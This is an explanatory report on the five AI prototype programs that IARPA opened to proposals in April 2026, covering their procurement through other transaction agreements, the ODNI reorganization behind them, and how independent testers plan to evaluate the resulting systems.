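# IARPA's Five AI Research Programs of April 2026

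## What IARPA announced in April 2026

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the government agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. On 29 April 2026 it opened five artificial intelligence programs to proposals from companies, universities and other outside teams. ARCADE would give electrical engineers an assistant for choosing components. COSMIC would monitor places using commercial satellite images, DECIPHER would find and define slang and coded terms, LocUS would work out where a video was recorded, and MOVES would look for signs of neurological disorders in ordinary footage of people. All five are part of a new scheme, the Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA), which funds short prototype projects through agreements exempt from most federal procurement rules.

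On 29 April 2026, IARPA called for proposals for five AI research programs. It had not yet picked anyone to do the work, and research could start only after it had read the proposals, chosen among them and signed agreements. IARPA (2026) wrote that it had "released" five research efforts, and the next day *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026), in the trade press, reported a launch. Both words could be misread as meaning that research had begun.

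### What IARPA and ODNI do

IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees and coordinates the US spy agencies. Congress created ODNI in 2004 because those agencies had failed to share what they knew about threats before the September 2001 attacks. The "intelligence community" has 18 members, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and much of ODNI's staff is on loan from other members, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

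IARPA's staff pick a technical problem that matters to the intelligence agencies, decide how to measure success, and pay outside teams, known as performers, to work on it. If a method works, an agency can take it over. Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, IARPA does not collect intelligence through human sources or intercepted communications. According to IARPA's *Our Programs*, it has started about 90 programs.

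Some of these programs are well known outside government. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, which began in 2011, ran a forecasting competition that gathered millions of predictions about world events over four years. The winning team later founded the company Good Judgment, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote *Superforecasting* about the work. Babel, which also began in 2011, funded speech recognition in languages such as Pashto, Tamil and Igbo. Janus, which began in 2014, worked on face recognition and reached 85% accuracy in verifying images at a false-match rate of one in 100,000.

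IARPA chose these examples itself, so they show its best results. They are still a useful comparison for the five new programs because they took years. Babel ran until about the end of 2016, and SILMARILS, a program for detecting traces of explosives and drugs from a distance, ran from 2016 to 2021. IARPA considers Babel's main legacy to be its datasets and Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for speech recognition. Other researchers could build on both, but neither was a finished tool for analysts.

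### ODNI 2.0 and the turn to near-term work

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced "ODNI 2.0", a reorganization meant mostly to shrink the office. She intended to cut it by more than 40% by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September and save over $700 million a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025). A senior official told CBS News that this would leave about 1,300 staff, down from roughly 2,000 in February 2025 and 1,500 by mid-August.

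Under the plan described in ODNI's *FACT SHEET*, the office would fold the core work of three centers (on foreign influence, on weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and on cyber threats) into its other units. It would also close the Strategic Futures Group, which mainly produced a report on global trends every four years. Gabbard gave duplication and political bias as her reasons, and the fact sheet is largely an argument for that view.

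Gabbard told IARPA to find and fund solutions to near-term gaps, and to stop investing in "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' needs. She also promised guidance that would let the agencies contract more quickly with some companies working on emerging technology.

The five programs follow fairly clearly from that order. IARPA tied them to ODNI 2.0 in the first line of its launch notice, and it plans 12 to 18 months for each prototype, whereas Babel had more than five years. In early May 2026, they were the only entry on IARPA's list of open research calls, *R&D OPPORTUNITIES*. The summary of the call in HigherGov's *Doi-Eta-Fy26-30* (2026) still includes the phrase "high-risk, high-payoff research", an older ambition that is hard to reconcile with an 18-month limit. IARPA says ETA is meant to close the gap between emerging solutions and their use by the agencies,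 which in practice means adapting methods that already exist in some form.

### From the first drafts to the close of the call

IARPA published draft overviews of the programs in November and December 2025. Most of the performance figures in circulation come from those drafts, which IARPA could still change before the final announcement. On 16 December, IARPA invited industry to a briefing where its staff would explain what they wanted and possible bidders could ask questions (*ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)*, 2025). The briefing took place on 7 January 2026 in Rockville, Maryland, and Aaron Lukas, the principal deputy director of national intelligence, spoke there.

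The formal call followed on 29 April. The Interior Business Center, the Interior Department office that handles contracts for other agencies, posted it on SAM.gov, the government's public site for contract notices, under the number DOI-ETA-FY26-30. An attachment describes each program and its metrics.

Lukas said in IARPA's launch notice that the programs would help by "bridging the technical gap between emerging solutions and successful application", which is almost word for word how IARPA had described ETA since December. Russell Miller, the director of IARPA, wanted the agency to be "the front door for the [intelligence community]'s emerging technology requirements". That seems to describe a change of role, from commissioning long research efforts to also matching what companies can nearly do already with what the spy agencies need soon.

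Teams bid in two stages. They first send a white paper, a short outline of their idea. If the reviewers are interested, they invite a full technical proposal and may also ask for a cost proposal. The reviewers weigh scientific merit, relevance to IARPA's mission and whether the resources are realistic, according to Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), a set of automated summaries of the call's documents.

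The government amended the call almost at once. It published answers to the first 19 questions from bidders on 5 May and to another 54 on 8 May, and it took questions until 13 May. It guaranteed that it would accept white papers until 27 May, and its program manager would decide how many were "sufficient." A third amendment came on 15 May.

The deadline for white papers was probably 1 June, five days after the guaranteed minimum. SAM.gov first listed a deadline of 30 June, but warned that its dates were flexible and that bidders should go by the announcement itself. At 3:34 p.m. on 1 June, the Interior Department posted a fourth amendment with a new deadline of 4:00 p.m. that day. The copy of that notice in GovernmentContracts' *DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026) no longer has the warning about flexible dates.

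By mid-June the call had reached its seventh amendment, and the contract-tracking site Cleat marked it as closed in *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026). The files there include new versions of the program attachment with the fifth and seventh amendments, so the late-April targets may not be final. The overall announcement covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030, and IARPA could presumably add other programs to it later.

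### The five programs

IARPA described the programs' aims and named their managers on its web page for the January briefing. The program lengths come from Govly's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026), which summarizes the original call and lists prototype periods of 12 to 18 months, depending on the program. That range covers DECIPHER and MOVES but doesn't give a separate figure for either, so the last column repeats it in every row.

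| Program | Full name | What teams would build | Program manager | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | Artificial Reasoning for Circuit Automation and Design Engineering | An assistant that reads technical documents and recommends circuit components | Chris Roberts | 12–18 months |
| COSMIC | Commercial Observation for Spatio-temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change | A layered, regularly updated model of a place, which AI agents can use to answer questions | Ashwini Deshpande | 12–18 months |
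| DECIPHER | None given | Software that detects unfamiliar or coded terms in text and speech and proposes definitions | Perry Sherouse | 12–18 months |
| LocUS | Location Using Sound | Software that estimates where a video clip comes from, using both sound and picture | Perry Sherouse | 12–18 months |
| MOVES | Movement Observation and Video-based Evaluation System | Algorithms that help clinicians diagnose a few movement disorders from imperfect video | Stergios Papadakis | 12–18 months |

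Each program starts from material that is plentiful but hard for agencies to get through: manufacturers' datasheets, commercial imagery, messages and speech in many languages, and video clips. IARPA does not expect classified proposals for any of the five, which makes it easier for companies and universities without security clearances to take part.

The programs differ in how well they fit Gabbard's order to concentrate on near-term gaps. ARCADE fits easily, since engineers who now search through thousands of technical documents by hand could use a working version immediately. MOVES fits worst. The use that IARPA puts first, helping a doctor during a video appointment, is much narrower than the long-term goal whose feasibility IARPA said the program would test, which is software that could assess many aspects of the health of individuals and whole populations from open-source data.

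### Since the call closed

As of early December 2026, there is no known public announcement of an award under the call, and the performers, start dates and budget are unknown. IARPA may already have signed agreements, since these can exist for some time before anyone announces them. In its May answers to bidders, the government confirmed that the programs were new, with no incumbent contractors, and gave no estimate of the agreements' value. If the first agreements date from around the end of 2026, prototype periods of 12 to 18 months would finish between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

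In July, IARPA announced the IARPA Solutions Marketplace, a digital platform for connecting companies with the intelligence agencies, and planned to give companies access from 1 August. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) presented it as a continuation of the effort behind the five programs. Jack Cooper, IARPA's acting deputy director, said the agency had needed a new and simpler route for industry partners. IARPA has had no known change of director since Miller spoke at the launch.

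ODNI has been much less stable. Gabbard's resignation became public on 22 May, while the white-paper window was still open, as Common Dreams' *'Good Riddance'* (2026) reported. Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage regulator with no background in national security, became acting director on 19 June. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, on 28 July. The vote was 51 to 47, with no Democrats in favor, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026).

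The office also kept shrinking. It had about 1,300 staff when Gabbard left in mid-June, close to the ODNI 2.0 target. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by late July it had lost about 200 people since the start of June, through firings and orders to return to their home agencies. Pulte announced a fifth round of terminations on the day of Clayton's confirmation. The cuts were heavy at the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, and light at the National Counterterrorism Center. It is unclear how much of the loss was at IARPA. Julia Curlee, a former White House intelligence official who had recently resigned from the CIA, said before the confirmation that neither Clayton nor the administration had explained what ODNI should be, "other than it should be smaller".

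This matters for the five programs because their short timetable comes from an order by a director who has since left. Clayton could keep that order or drop it. There is some reason to expect continuity, at least for work on AI, because Clayton took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In November he received a further temporary assignment, to lead the White House cyber office until the Senate acts on a permanent nominee (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

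## The Emerging Technology Accelerator and the prototype agreement

IARPA plans to pay for all five programs through prototype other transaction agreements. An "other transaction" is an agreement that Congress lets some agencies use in place of a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. It binds both sides as a contract would, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies the standard terms of government contracts, does not apply to it. The agency and the performer negotiate their own terms on payment, ownership of the results and how either side can withdraw.

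The law defines "prototype" broadly. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype can be a proof of concept, a model, a new use of commercial technology, a round of agile development or a demonstration that something is useful in practice. It need not be a physical object or ready for daily use.

DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) groups prototype agreements with procurement contracts because the government uses both to acquire things for its own direct benefit. An agency uses a grant to support work that serves the public, without expecting a product for itself. With a prize, competitors cover their own costs and the agency pays only those who reach a published goal.

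A prototype agreement suits an agency that wants to pay a chosen team to build a new tool, such as ARCADE, the assistant for choosing circuit components, and to stay involved while the team builds it. An agency that wanted 200 licenses for an existing design tool would sign a procurement contract. It could also give a university a grant to study how engineers choose parts, or offer a prize for the best score on a public test.

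Research contracts would also work, and IARPA has often used them. IARPA's *Effective Quantitative Antenna Limits for Performance (EQuAL-P) Program*, a call that a Navy center issued on its behalf, followed the FAR's rules for research contracts. In another call, IARPA (2022) required white papers, as it does now, but offered only procurement contracts. The type of agreement is therefore a bigger change than the two-stage application, which IARPA has used before.

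### The legal authority and the Interior Department's role

Section 4022 gives the power to make prototype agreements to the Defense Department, which does not include IARPA. In December 2022 Congress gave the director of national intelligence the same power, with some changes, in section 3024 of title 50. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* prints the provision as paragraph (n)(6), but according to the notes in a later version of the Code, a December 2025 law relettered it as (m)(6).

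This is probably the authority behind the five programs. The public summaries of the call name no statute, but IARPA (2026) cited (m)(6) for its Solutions Marketplace three months later, and the qualifying conditions that Smith reported for the five programs come from section 4022. Some doubt remains because *Acquisition Services* (2024), a fact sheet from the Interior Business Center, which issued the call, lists authority to make such agreements for the Defense Department. Bidders would face much the same conditions under either authority, except that the intelligence version limits each agreement to $75 million and requires the work to support intelligence activities.

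The Interior Department's role is administrative. Its Interior Business Center sells contracting services to 40 other federal agencies, according to the center's *Assisted Acquisition Services*. In Interior's terms, IARPA is the "requesting agency", which has the need, and the center is the "servicing agency", which handles the buying. This arrangement is long-standing. Carter (2011), in *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Program Proposer's Day*, told bidders for an earlier IARPA program that Interior's contracting office represented IARPA from before an award until the close-out.

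Experienced staff matter more for other transactions than for ordinary contracts because negotiators cannot rely on standard clauses. One part of the Defense Department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, that it had turned down some requests for production agreements because it lacked experienced officials (*Other Transaction Agreements*, 2025). The Interior Business Center has more than 180 certified contracting staff and advertises experience with these agreements.

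### From white paper to agreement

Teams can submit a white paper at any time while IARPA lists the program as active, and the government told bidders in May that it would evaluate every one. According to HigherGov, a full proposal must divide the work into tasks with waypoints for measuring progress, list each deliverable and its associated rights, and set out the risks and a schedule. The templates that Sweetspot summarizes also include a data management plan, a conflict-of-interest certification and a three-chart summary.

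The team's cost proposal itemizes its costs for each period of the work, including software, intellectual property and travel. The team cannot use the money to build facilities or commercialize the technology. The reviewers' technical judgment and the available funding then determine who gets an offer, and the Interior Business Center negotiates the terms.

DARPA's *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, a template for prototype agreements, shows what IARPA's agreements might look like. DARPA pays a fixed amount for each milestone the performer reaches, and the government stays involved throughout. A team that misses a milestone does not get that payment, however much it has spent. IARPA may write its agreements differently, although Govly also reports that continued funding depends on performance.

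Negotiation can be slow. GAO heard of lead times from about one month to 16 months for the 18 weapons projects in its 2025 audit. By that standard, the lack of a known award seven months after IARPA opened the call is not unusual.

### Who can receive an agreement

Section 4022 requires a prototype project to meet at least one of four conditions:

- At least one non-traditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
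- All significant participants outside the government are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the total cost.
- A senior procurement official determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Smith's article includes only the first three, which are the ones most bidders would use. A non-traditional defense contractor is, roughly, a company that has not in the past year performed a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. The label depends on a company's contracting history and is a poor guide to its size. GAO counts Microsoft and AstraZeneca as non-traditional in its list of the biggest recipients of defense other transactions.

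A university that bids alone should qualify as a nonprofit research institution doing all of the work, and the government confirmed in its May answers that academic institutions can receive these agreements. A US university must also file a letter showing that its officials consent. IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this requirement to Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, which allows contracts with academic institutions only with such consent.

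A start-up can easily meet the conditions. Small businesses count as non-traditional, so a start-up meets the first two without contributing its own money. A foreign start-up would probably need a US partner to lead the bid, judging from the listing on Granted AI, a site that collects funding opportunities.

A large traditional contractor such as Lockheed Martin, bidding alone on a $6 million prototype, would have to find $2 million from non-federal sources, most likely its own funds, or persuade an official to declare exceptional circumstances. Defense agencies generally cannot count money that a company spent before the agreement took effect toward this share. Congress lifted that restriction for intelligence agencies, which may make the requirement a little easier to meet.

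Finding a partner would usually be cheaper. If the contractor brings in a start-up that supplies a key technology, the team meets the first condition without having to share the cost. In most of GAO's 18 weapons projects, a traditional contractor led the work and non-traditional companies were subcontractors. About 94% of the Defense Department's spending commitments on other transactions in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that cited significant non-traditional participation, but the department did not know how much of that $59 billion reached the non-traditional companies. Meeting the condition is therefore fairly weak evidence that newcomers are getting the money.

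### Who controls the results

IARPA would like broad rights to what the teams produce. In May the government encouraged bidders to offer "Unlimited Rights" if they could, which would let it use, change and share the work for any purpose. The alternative, "Government Purpose Rights", lets the government and its contractors use the results for government business, while the team keeps the commercial rights. Whatever a team offers, its restrictions should not get in the way of handing the technology to an agency.

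An agency that cannot give its software to another agency, or hire a second company to maintain it, depends on whoever built it. IARPA's *ARCADE DRAFT program overview* (2025) also excluded research that uses proprietary data if doing so would restrict the government's ability to transfer the technology or the data.

The same terms could put off the companies IARPA most wants to attract. If a start-up's main asset is a model it trained on its own data, giving the government unlimited rights to that model could let competitors obtain it. GAO has found that worries about intellectual property are one reason some non-traditional companies avoid defense work. A start-up could propose to license its existing product on commercial terms and give the government broad rights only to what it builds with IARPA's money. ARCADE's draft preference for systems in which teams can replace the underlying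 language model would fit that arrangement well, though it's unclear how much of the arrangement IARPA would accept.

### From prototype to production

Under Section 4022, the government can follow a prototype with a production award without holding another competition if it chose the team competitively and the team completed the prototype successfully. IARPA's open call should meet the first condition. The government can do this even if the call never mentioned production.

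Congress added further tests for intelligence agencies. Officials must have consulted the product's intended users and documented a survey of comparable products on the market. If the product is software, users must also have ways to give continuing feedback, and the software must be able to work with other systems. The production contract must require up-to-date versions. These tests seem well chosen for AI tools, which can become outdated within months and may be ignored by analysts if nobody asked them what they needed.

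An agency still has to want the tool and find the money for it. Of the 18 weapons projects GAO examined, only two planned to go straight into production this way. Ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for more development and testing first, two planned to keep using prototype agreements, and four had not decided. IARPA's programs may be more likely to go straight into production, since defense officials told GAO that doing so is easier for small projects, such as a software application, than for large weapons.

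### The case for short programs and lighter rules

The case for the accelerator in IARPA's notices and Gabbard's order depends on four claims: commercial AI moves faster than long research programs, commercial tools do not fit intelligence work as they are, short prototypes can close the gap, and lighter rules attract new companies. IARPA has not laid these out as a single argument.

Commercial AI is clearly advancing quickly. A five-year program that settled on its methods in 2021 would have started with language models older than ChatGPT. Even 18 months may be too long to commit to one model, and IARPA appears to agree, since its ARCADE draft calls the ability to switch to future language models "highly desirable". The Pentagon's experience also gives some support for shorter programs. GAO still found "slow, linear development approaches" there in 2026, although it was looking at weapons.

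But fast commercial progress could equally be a reason to wait two years and buy the finished product. Long programs have also produced things that companies had little reason to make, such as the Babel program's speech datasets. IARPA's case for paying for prototypes now depends on its claim that commercial tools will not fit intelligence work without help.

That claim is stronger for some programs than for others. Intelligence data can be fragmentary, multilingual and deliberately misleading, and a company cannot tune its product on classified records it has never seen. A business also has little commercial reason to work out where an anonymous video was recorded. The claim is weaker for choosing circuit components, because engineers at ordinary electronics companies have the same problem and would pay for a solution. ARCADE is also unclassified, and its collection is expected to contain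 tens of thousands of datasheets. A good result there would not show how well the assistant performs on an agency's own records, but independent tests on unseen material should at least expose tools that work only in demonstrations.

The claim that short prototypes close the gap has the least evidence, partly because the Defense Department, the largest user of these agreements, has kept poor records. In fiscal year 2024 it committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements and $2 billion to production agreements of the same type. It had no reliable way to track how many prototypes led to standard production contracts. When it collected the data by hand for a report to Congress, it listed 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven belonged on the list.

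Congress has left a similar gap for the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence must report each year on the number, participants, purpose and amount of their other transactions, but can choose whether to include follow-on production awards. Another provision, in the law of December 2025, may help because it gave ODNI and five large intelligence agencies until mid-September 2026 to develop measures of how well they adopt emerging technology. They must brief Congress on the results by 18 December.

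Individual cases have had mixed results. The Army's augmented-reality headset closely resembles the accelerator's basic idea, because Microsoft adapted a commercial product to a specialized government use. The production agreement was worth up to $21.9 billion, but the Army scaled it back after technical problems and delays. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and planned a new competition. In 2018, the Defense Department signed a prototype agreement for an IT system to support background investigations, planning full deployment in 2019, but the project ran into several delays. By contrast, the Army signed prototype agreements for a ground-based air defense system in 2018 and 2019 and fielded the first vehicles in 2021.

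The type of agreement probably did not decide these outcomes. Defense officials told GAO that a well-written agreement cannot make up for a poorly planned project. Bennet (2026), in *GAO Report*, wrote that GAO blamed immature technologies for delays in weapons programs in its latest annual review. IARPA can reply that it has picked small software projects, where failure costs little, and that it wants methods that already exist in some form. This is a good reply for ARCADE, though the program's draft excludes proposals that merely integrate existing software. The reply is weaker for MOVES, because nobody yet knows whether that program's long-term goal is feasible.

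A successful software prototype can still take years to reach its users. In September 2023 the Space Force signed agreements with four teams for missile-warning software. Officials said the lighter process had cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection, but they did not expect a production award until 2028.

Lighter rules seem to bring in new companies. Non-traditional companies made up 80% to 85% of the members of four defense consortia that GAO examined, and they led about 50% to 60% of the projects. The money is more concentrated, with ten recipients accounting for 57% of the $62.9 billion that the Defense Department committed to other transactions in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Four of the ten were organizations that manage consortia and pass most of the money on, four were traditional contractors, and the other two were Microsoft and AstraZeneca.

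The gain in speed is less dependable. One official told GAO that proposals usually arrived within one to two months, compared with three to six for a standard contract. But the Defense Department's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster, because the two sides can end up negotiating every term.

The government also gives up some protection. Standard contracts give it more information about a contractor's costs, and one official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have got a better deal under the FAR. Some agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent. Section 4022 generally guarantees GAO the right to examine records only for agreements above $5 million, and it exempts companies that have had no other agreement giving the government audit access in the past year. GAO could therefore have no guaranteed right to examine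 the records of a start-up new to government work, even on a larger prototype.

The government must still use competition as far as practicable, and procurement ethics rules still apply. The looser oversight seems a reasonable trade-off for an 18-month software project with fixed payments, but it would be harder to defend for a large production award.

### The Solutions Marketplace

In August 2026 IARPA went further in the same direction with its Solutions Marketplace. IARPA had chosen the five problems for the accelerator, but in the marketplace companies, universities and individuals pitch whatever they think the intelligence agencies need. An interested agency can go straight to negotiating an award. IARPA's announcement covers 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2027, and the Applied Research Institute, an outside organization, manages the platform.

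A pitch consists of a video of up to five minutes, five slides and a form, all unclassified and free of proprietary information. The topics include secure communications, the security of AI systems, biometric recognition and automating research paperwork, and there is an open category for anything else relevant. Each month a panel of at least three experts, one each from government, industry and academia, scores the new submissions. Technical merit counts for 45%, the effect on the intelligence mission for 30%, the description of the problem for 15% and the pricing model for 10%. A government official then decides whether each pitch is "awardable".

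Awardable pitches stay in the marketplace for 24 months, with no promise that anyone will buy. IARPA planned to let government users search the first batch from September. An agency can then sign an agreement for research, a prototype or production "without further competition", because IARPA treats the panel's review as the competition the law requires. In *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*, Host (2026) considered this "ready to award" design the marketplace's most innovative feature and noted that the Air Force's Platform One uses it too.

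The process is attractive to small companies because a single video can lead to awards from several agencies, and a company that fails gets comments from the assessors and can try again the next month. But competition is limited, because the panel rates each pitch against a general scoring guide rather than against rival bids for the same job. The panel scores how clearly a company explains its pricing but not the price itself, since the rules forbid submitting actual rates.

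Industry assessors may judge competitors' pitches. IARPA bars them from assessing their own products or those of companies in which they have a financial interest, and says it will watch for inconsistent ratings.

The biggest difference from the five programs is in the evidence. IARPA plans independent tests of the ARCADE or LocUS software before an agency adopts it, whereas a marketplace product can become awardable based on a video. An agency can still ask for a trial before buying, and probably should for AI tools.

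## How the prototypes will be tested

IARPA plans to have an independent test and evaluation team of government and contractor staff run each system on data its developers have not seen and calculate the scores, rather than rely only on the developers' own reports. Three draft IARPA overviews, *ARCADE*, *Commercial Observation for Spatio-temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change (COSMIC)* and *LocUS (Location Using Sound)*, describe nearly the same procedure. According to Sweetspot, the final program attachment also stresses independent testing.

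### Running the software without its authors

Each team delivers its system in a software container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run on another computer. The team also hands over the source code, and the testers must be able to retrain the system's models. For ARCADE and COSMIC, the testers may retrain the models on different data, which would help them see how much a good score depends on the team's training data.

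The testers keep the test data "sequestered", meaning that teams do not see it before scoring, though COSMIC would also use some shared test data. The ARCADE and COSMIC tests take place in a closed computing environment, which probably means one without an internet connection. A system that relies on a commercial model running on its maker's servers would not work there, so teams would need models they can install locally. The LocUS draft does not mention a closed environment.

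IARPA has used this approach before. Under the *ActEV 2021 SDL Evaluation Plan* (2021) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, developers sent NIST their software for detecting activities in video, and NIST evaluated it independently. NIST also offered a "take-home" version, in which participants downloaded the test videos, ran their software on their own hardware and sent in the results. A take-home test is easier to join, but the organizers have to trust that nobody tuned a system to the test videos.

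People can help train systems for LocUS and COSMIC, but the systems must run without human operators during tests. In ARCADE's draft, IARPA expects "some manual human involvement", which makes sense for an assistant that engineers will question through a chat window. The draft still excludes approaches that need a lot of manual effort. Some of ARCADE's results, such as the time an engineer saves, will therefore depend on the participants as well as the software.

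### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a system searches 1,000 satellite images, of which 50 show new construction. It flags 40 images, and 30 of those show new construction. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of relevant images it found, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

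The F1 score here is about 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by flagging everything. A system that flagged all 1,000 images would have 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is 0.525, but the F1 score is about 0.10.

ARCADE's draft uses versions of precision and recall that count only the top results, because an engineer is unlikely to read a list of 500 parts. If a library contains eight suitable voltage regulators and six of them appear in the first ten results, "precision at 10" is 60% and "recall at 10" is 75%.

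### Why most alarms can be false

Precision also depends on how rare the target is. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both relevant and irrelevant items, and one item in 1,000 is relevant. Among 100,000 items, 100 are relevant, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 items. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

The same detector would have a precision of 95% if half the items in a test were relevant. A precision score is therefore a poor guide to performance in the field unless relevant items are about as common in the test as in practice. If one item in 1,000 is relevant, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

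### CE90

The LocUS and COSMIC drafts measure the accuracy of location estimates with CE90, the radius around the true position within which 90% of estimates fall. Suppose a system locates ten videos, nine with errors of 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 150, 180 and 240 meters and one with an error of 30 kilometers. Nine of the ten estimates are within 240 meters, so the system's CE90 is 240 meters. That would meet LocUS's draft target of less than 250 meters, although the average error is about 3.1 kilometers.

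CE90 doesn't measure how far off the worst tenth of the estimates are. For an analyst looking for a hostage, an answer in the wrong city could be much worse than no answer. CE90 also doesn't show which estimates those are, so a user would need a reliable confidence figure with each answer.

The number of test videos also affects how reliable the result is. If a system's true rate of landing within 250 meters were exactly 90%, a test with 100 videos would usually give a result between about 84% and 96%. A narrow pass or fail on a test of that size would therefore be weak evidence of whether the system meets the requirement.

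### Short programs with frequent tests

The three drafts have different timetables:

| Program | Planned length | Software due (month) | Independent tests (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | 12 months, in two six-month phases | 5, 11 | 6, 12 |
| LocUS | 15 months | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 |
| COSMIC | 18 months | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 |

COSMIC's draft mentions nine evaluation milestones but lists only six. Six is probably right, since the program manager's January slides also have evaluations every three months.

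By comparison, IARPA told bidders for an earlier program that its programs run from three to five years. Video LINCS, which IARPA presented to industry in 2024, was to last 48 months in three phases (ExecutiveGov, 2024). It aims to recognize the same person or object across a collection of videos and work out where each one was. The first phase would show whether this is feasible for people, and the second would extend it to vehicles. According to Biometric Update's *Soft biometrics experts wanted on teams tabling proposals for IARPA video re-ID*, the system starts without a gallery of known objects and must determine whether an object is new.

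A phase of Video LINCS would last 16 months on average, longer than all of LocUS. In BRIAR, an older IARPA program, teams spent the first 18 months exploring the problem and were to deliver interim systems for evaluation in the next 18, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. LocUS teams must deliver software in their second month, so they will more or less have to arrive with a working system.

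Frequent tests should help with such short deadlines. LocUS teams get up to four rounds of independent results before their last test, and COSMIC teams get five. ARCADE teams get only one, and report their own measurements between the independent tests. In all three programs the last test comes in the final month, which leaves little or no time to fix problems it reveals.

### How IARPA tested MATERIAL

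MATERIAL is one example of how an IARPA evaluation works. The program started in October 2017 and was to run for 47 months, according to IARPA's *MATERIAL*. Its teams built systems that let an analyst type a query in English, find relevant text and speech in languages such as Somali, Pashto and Kazakh, and read a short English summary of why each result was relevant.

*Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (Tong and Zavorin, 2021) sets out the rules for the final period. Teams could study one set of documents in detail and use another to check their systems, but they had to treat the evaluation set as a blind test. They received about 300 open queries per language to experiment with. Only results on about 1,000 closed queries counted toward the final score, and the systems had to answer those without human help.

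MATERIAL's teams ran their own systems on the evaluation documents and uploaded the results, so the test relied on the teams to follow the rules. Containers remove much of that reliance. MATERIAL also banned third-party commercial software from the teams' systems, whereas COSMIC's purpose is to make intelligence data usable by commercial AI.

MATERIAL's main score took account of the rarity of relevant documents by penalizing false alarms heavily:

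Score = 1 − (miss rate + 40 × false-alarm rate)

A perfect system scores 1 and a system that returns nothing scores 0. The target was 0.6. A system that missed 20% of the relevant documents could reach that only if it flagged at most 0.5% of the irrelevant ones. The detector that is right 95% of the time would score −1.05.

At the next step, human judges read the English summaries and decided whether each document was relevant. They could reject correct results as well as false alarms, and they never saw the documents the system had missed. In the satellite example, suppose a judge rejected eight of the ten false alarms and three of the 30 correct results. Precision would rise from 75% to 93%, and recall would fall from 60% to 54%. For the last two languages, the program raised the weight on false alarms at this step from 40 to 600 to encourage summaries that helped judges reject false alarms.

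*Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry et al., 2025) reports that the University of Southern California team's system beat the other teams' systems in five of six evaluation conditions in the final phase. The winning system could still be too weak for analysts to use.

Comparing scores over time was harder, because a lower score in a new language could reflect a more difficult language rather than a worse system. *The Effect of Linguistic Parameters in CLIR Performance* (Rubino, 2020) described how the program looked for features of languages that correlated with performance, so that it could measure progress across languages. After an evaluation in October 2019, the program also opened the Lithuanian test collection and the output of all three teams to outside analysis. Galuscakova, Oard and colleagues studied them in *MATERIALizing Cross-Language Information Retrieval* (2020).

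IARPA (2021) said that the teams had "exceeded expectations" but gave no scores. Researchers at a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University provided better evidence when they used the program's models and lessons to build search tools for Chinese and Russian, which were not among MATERIAL's nine languages. Even so, after four years of work, the approach was not yet a standard tool for analysts. Rubino, the program's manager, predicted that it would become one, but only with continued investment.

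### Using AI to write and mark the tests

COSMIC will automate more of its evaluation than MATERIAL. Deshpande (2026), in *Commercial Observation for Spatio-Temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change*, told bidders that the testers would use AI to design tests and evaluate the results. They will also use a set of AI agents to try out the systems. The tests will get harder as teams improve, and may include types of data that are new to the teams.

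An AI tester is useful because COSMIC has to combine too many kinds of sensors, resolutions and viewing angles for people to write and mark questions about every combination every three months. The tester could also look for weak spots and write more questions about them.

The main risk is that the AI marker makes the same mistakes as the system it is marking, especially if both use the same commercial model. If a system invents a building in a predicted image, an AI marker might accept it because it looks plausible. Deshpande plans to compare generated images with real images the testers have held back, which should catch many such errors. Answers to open questions are harder to check, but people could mark a random sample and measure how often they disagree with the AI.

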